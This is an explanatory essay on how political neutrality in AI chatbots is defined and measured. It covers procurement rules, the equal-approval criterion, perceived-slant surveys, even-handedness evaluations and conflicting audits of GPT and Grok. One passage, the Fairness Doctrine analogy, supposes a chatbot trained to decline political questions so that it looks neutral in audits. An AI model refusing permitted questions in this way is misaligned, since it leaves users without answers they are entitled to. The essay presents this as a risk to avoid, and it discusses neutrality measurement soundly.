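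In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into their contracts, and to obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and a description of the model. The office also asked for a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The guidance sets no maximum level of slant and prescribes no test for measuring it, so two agencies could examine the same model and disagree about whether it complies.

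The order also takes a position on a contested question by using diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. Stray and colleagues include workplace DEI among their 20 controversial issues, and by their standard a neutral answer has to satisfy both supporters and opponents of such programmes. A procurement officer might accept that answer as balanced or reject it for promoting the dogma. The order's text supports either decision, though accepting the answer fits better with its demand for nonpartisan tools.

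An American precedent for such rules is the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on the blog Free Systems, reports a widespread belief that many broadcasters responded by avoiding controversial subjects. A chatbot developer could similarly train a model to decline political questions. The model would look neutral in some audits but would not help users who wanted answers.

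Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers should look for ways to approximate it. A rule-maker therefore has to say which approximation is acceptable, and the order does not specify one.

### One rule, several verdicts

Most of the rules above depend on someone deciding that a question is contested. The same page of the Model Spec could lead a model to treat "do immigrants commit more crime?" as a factual question and report the statistics, or as a political controversy and describe two camps.

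In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He and colleagues had a panel of models apply written principles to 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They found that models could reach different verdicts from the same rule. Courts face the same difficulty, but they publish their reasons and a higher court can correct them. The researchers point out that the usual process for training a model on principles has no such safeguards.

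He and colleagues borrow two remedies from law for rules that models interpret differently. Suppose the rule is "Do not demean people", and the recipient of "Nice work, genius" wants help writing an equally sarcastic reply. Three models on a panel of five refuse because sarcasm demeans, while two help because the sender used that tone first. The first remedy is to rewrite the rule, as a legislature amends an unclear statute, perhaps by adding "except by returning a tone they have already used". The second keeps the wording but gives every model instructions for reading it, for example to give words their ordinary meaning or to choose the narrower reading when in doubt. Lawyers call such instructions canons of interpretation. In the team's tests, both remedies made the panel's judgments more consistent.

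Consistency makes a chatbot easier to predict, but it doesn't show that the panel has reached the right verdict. Whoever added the exception about tone decided the case, and outcomes also depend, less visibly, on the choice of canons. Reading prohibitions narrowly will permit more sarcasm, but also more of everything else that the rules may or may not forbid.

### Equal approval from each side

One way to avoid arguing over the word "neutral" is to ask people who disagree whether an answer is fair to their side. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a rule called maximum equal approval. In its first version, people on each side judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, and as many as possible should say yes, at the same rate on each side. Stray rejects defining neutrality as never changing anybody's political opinions, because a chatbot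 that followed that rule would have to hide good arguments or even lie.

Suppose 100 employees ask whether their company should ban sarcasm in messages. Forty want a ban, 40 oppose one, and 20 think each team should decide. The table shows how many in each group would say an answer fairly includes their view.

| Answer | For a ban (40) | Against (40) | Let teams decide (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The case for and the case against | 78% | 76% | 20% |
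| B. The same, with a sentence on team rules | 72% | 71% | 45% |
| C. Equal space for all three views | 61% | 60% | 58% |
| D. Declines to discuss it | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If the evaluator recognises only the first two groups, answer A wins. D serves those groups equally, but everyone in them is better off with A. If the evaluator recognises all three, C wins because the gap between the best- and worst-served groups is only 3 points, compared with 27 under B and 58 under A. However, the share of all employees who feel included falls from about 66% under A to 60% under C. Whether the smaller gap justifies that drop depends on how much weight the 20 should get, and the rule already fixes that weight by counting groups equally whatever their size.

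The result therefore depends on who qualifies as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that first fixes the number of sides, k, and then guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With three sides, a group needs 34 of the 100 employees, so the 20 have no guarantee, but with five sides they are just enough. People then have to argue about k instead of which views deserve a place, and the choice of k is at least harder to rig in favour of a particular view.

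A group can also gain by misreporting its approval. Suppose 72% of the ban's supporters and 70% of its opponents approve of one answer, while 60% of supporters and 80% of opponents approve of another. The first answer wins because the gap between the groups is smaller. But if opponents claim that only 35% of them approve of it, its gap grows to 37 points and the second answer, which they prefer, wins. Participants in a one-off survey have little reason to do this, but activists might if they knew that their ratings would train a chatbot.

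The rule works worst when one side is wrong about a fact. Suppose people ask whether a flu injection can give them flu. It can't, but some people believe it can.

| Answer | People who know it can't | People who believe it does |
|---|---|---|
| "No", with the evidence | 90% | 15% |
| "No", explaining why people can feel ill afterwards | 84% | 38% |
| "Opinions differ", with both views | 55% | 50% |

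Equal approval selects the last answer, which is false balance. Stray and colleagues tested only questions of value. They expect the rule to push models towards accuracy on other questions too, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave this to future research. In this example, the informed group's approval does fall, from 90% to 55%, but the misleading answer still wins because the other group's approval rises. Their expectation could hold if many mistaken people came to approve of a good explanation, as some do with the second answer here.

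Stray and colleagues have a better reply to the objection that equal treatment favours whoever already has power. Minorities are often the weaker side, and a rule that counts a small side as much as a large one gives each member of the small side more influence. The researchers accept that one side's approval may sometimes deserve more weight.

### What happened when people on both sides rated answers

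Stray and colleagues tried the idea on 20 divisive US issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and generated eight answers to each. Five models each gave their ordinary answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and one "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The main question was whether they approved of the answer, and their approval was closely related to their ratings of whether it included their view.

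The table gives average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree". The last column shows how often each answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
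| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The two sides rated Grok's answers almost the same, but equal ratings aren't enough, because on 95% of the issues some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. On average, people rated the balanced answer less than 10% lower than one that took their own side, so a partisan could plausibly keep using a balanced chatbot.

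Some cases are harder than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one on their side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Such people object to any mention of the other side, so better wording is unlikely to help. Charged questions also lowered approval, so a test that uses only polite, neutral prompts will overstate how much angry users approve of a model's answers.

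### Asking readers to spot a slant

In an earlier study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans the answers in pairs and asked them directly about slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Readers perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, and xAI's as the second most slanted, despite the company's promises of unbiased output.

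Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The tendency of people with strong views to see even fair coverage as hostile to their side doesn't fully explain this agreement, because it should have led Democrats to see a right-wing slant.

When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers of both parties found the answers less biased and trusted them more. A neutral answer from a Google model on the death penalty gave arguments from both sides and noted that US states remain divided. An answer from an Alibaba model had argued only for abolition, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

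However, an answer that seems slanted isn't necessarily wrong. Hall accepts that readers may see a correct statement as biased and an incorrect one as neutral, and that some facts or principles should outweigh how an answer looks. The study reduces this risk by choosing questions about values, but the risk would return if a developer trained a model to minimise perceived slant on every subject. Comparison with coverage scores also suggested that an answer can look neutral because it represents hardly anyone.

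### Equal treatment on request

Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for persuasive essays arguing for each party's health policy. A Claude model grades whether the two replies show equal depth, engagement and quality. The evaluation separately records refusals and whether the replies acknowledge opposing views. Two Claude models scored 95% and 94% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*. Anthropic reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did about as well as Claude.

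Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, which it had also trained towards a related ideal, answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". As a check, it had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If a model writes a rousing essay for one party and a polite paragraph about the complexity of the issue for the other, it treats them unequally even though the second reply is neutral in tone. Claude's stricter grading seems right here, but the size of Llama's deficit depends on the grader.

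A chatbot can treat political sides equally when asked to argue for them and still lean strongly towards one when nobody asks for a side. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured both behaviours in 27 models. They had each model write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, first without a role and then as eight extreme characters, such as an economically right-wing authoritarian. Another model rated the essays. The ratings gave each model a default position, on economic and social scales from −10 to 10, and a "window" showing the range of political positions it would argue for.

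Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest window, 67% of the map, but its default was well to the left and liberal (−5.1 on both scales). DeepSeek-R1 was close to the centre by default (−1.4 and 1.2), but its window covered about 1%. Gemini would be better for someone who wants help arguing an unusual position, while DeepSeek would give more centrist text to someone who never gives instructions. A small window could mean that a model refuses a role or plays it badly, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two. A developer may also have good reasons for making a model refuse some extreme roles.

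### Two audits that disagree about ChatGPT's model

The Washington Post put political questions to six models in mid-2026 and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments and Gemini offered both sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Its answers supported higher taxes on the wealthy, for example, and opposed the death penalty. The Decoder also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time.

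A few weeks later, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) found OpenAI's model to be the most balanced of six. The study, led from Chalmers University of Technology, concerned the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers combined 107 proposals, such as adopting the euro or introducing a third legal gender, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief. Each combination had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, which made 148,302 requests in Swedish across the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

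For the neutral versions, the table shows the number of proposals, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts had the same label.

| Model | Mostly balanced texts | Mostly one-sided texts in favour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

The Post's test found GPT one-sided in about four answers out of five, while the Swedish audit found it mostly balanced on 72% of proposals. The audits used different scales, but that doesn't explain the contradiction, because both measure how often a model gives only one side. The Swedish table can't show which way a model leans, since "pro" means in favour of the proposal, whether the proposal is left-wing or right-wing.

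Differences between the model versions may explain more. The Post tested GPT-5.5, while Bruinsma and colleagues tested the 5 May 2026 version of "GPT Chat Latest", a name that OpenAI can assign to a new model at any time. The Gemini and Claude versions also differed, so only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 appear in both audits. DeepSeek was one-sided in both, and 70% of its answers to the Post contained only left-leaning arguments. The Swedish tasks therefore don't make every model look balanced, so something about the GPT version, or how it handles such tasks, must be involved.

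The tasks are the other likely cause. A direct question such as "Should the death penalty be abolished?" prompts the model to take a side. A policy brief normally covers objections, and the Swedish study allowed several hundred words for them. Political context may also matter, since the training data contain far more argument about American controversies than about Swedish fuel taxes. Giving both GPT versions both sets of tasks would separate these explanations and cost little. Until someone does this, it is too general to say either that ChatGPT is left-leaning or that it is balanced.

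The wording of the requests is another reason to interpret the Swedish results carefully. The paper's example of a neutral request is for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already asks for one side. This probably helps explain why no model opposed any proposal in most of its texts. On average, texts from the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals point in opposite political directions. The texts seem to reflect the wording of the request more than a political view.

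The distances between models and parties only weakly support the conclusion of Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Bruinsma and colleagues scored each party at −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal and calculated how far each model's average score was from the party's. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal. Its distance from a party would be 1 where the party agreed or disagreed and 2 where it did so completely, so the nearest party would be the one with the mildest answers, whichever side it took. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but no difference between parties was statistically reliable. The planned check of the labels by human coders was also incomplete.

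Comparisons between models on the same proposal are more reliable, because every model received the same request. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. The Post tested the same version and found that Grok gave only left-leaning arguments more often than it gave only right-leaning ones. Both findings can hold because a model can lean left on most American questions and still be more conservative than its competitors on several Swedish ones.

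### Forced choices, errors and omissions

The design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms and told them, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

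The objection is fair but limited. As with human raters, a forced choice hides how close the alternatives were, so the 97% shows a consistent direction but not necessarily a strong preference. The result matters most for users who insist on a name. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that researchers in Denmark used a questionnaire from the 2022 election and found that all the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties when asked for voting advice. Asking for a recommendation seems to reveal preferences that writing tasks can hide.

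An answer can also be balanced but factually wrong. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The measures of slant might not detect an invented voting record, particularly if the model invented one for each candidate.

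Most audits look for bias between left and right, but chatbots also interpret grief, marriage and forgiveness for their users. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes two studies of how they do it. In the first, researchers asked 20 models about 182 pairs of religious conversions, each in both directions. The models generally encouraged people to join Catholicism or Sikhism and were more cautious about leaving, but did the reverse for atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses. This paired design, which Anthropic also used for politics, works in both cases because researchers can detect unequal treatment without deciding which religion or political view is right.

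The second study found that models mentioned religion less often than people expected, a problem that pairs can't reveal. The researchers gave 27 models 150 everyday questions about matters such as grief and family conflict, and asked 1,125 people from 14 religious categories what they expected of the answers. A secular answer to a grieving person may contain nothing that any believer would call biased, and it treats every faith alike by mentioning none, so the researchers needed the survey to find the omission.
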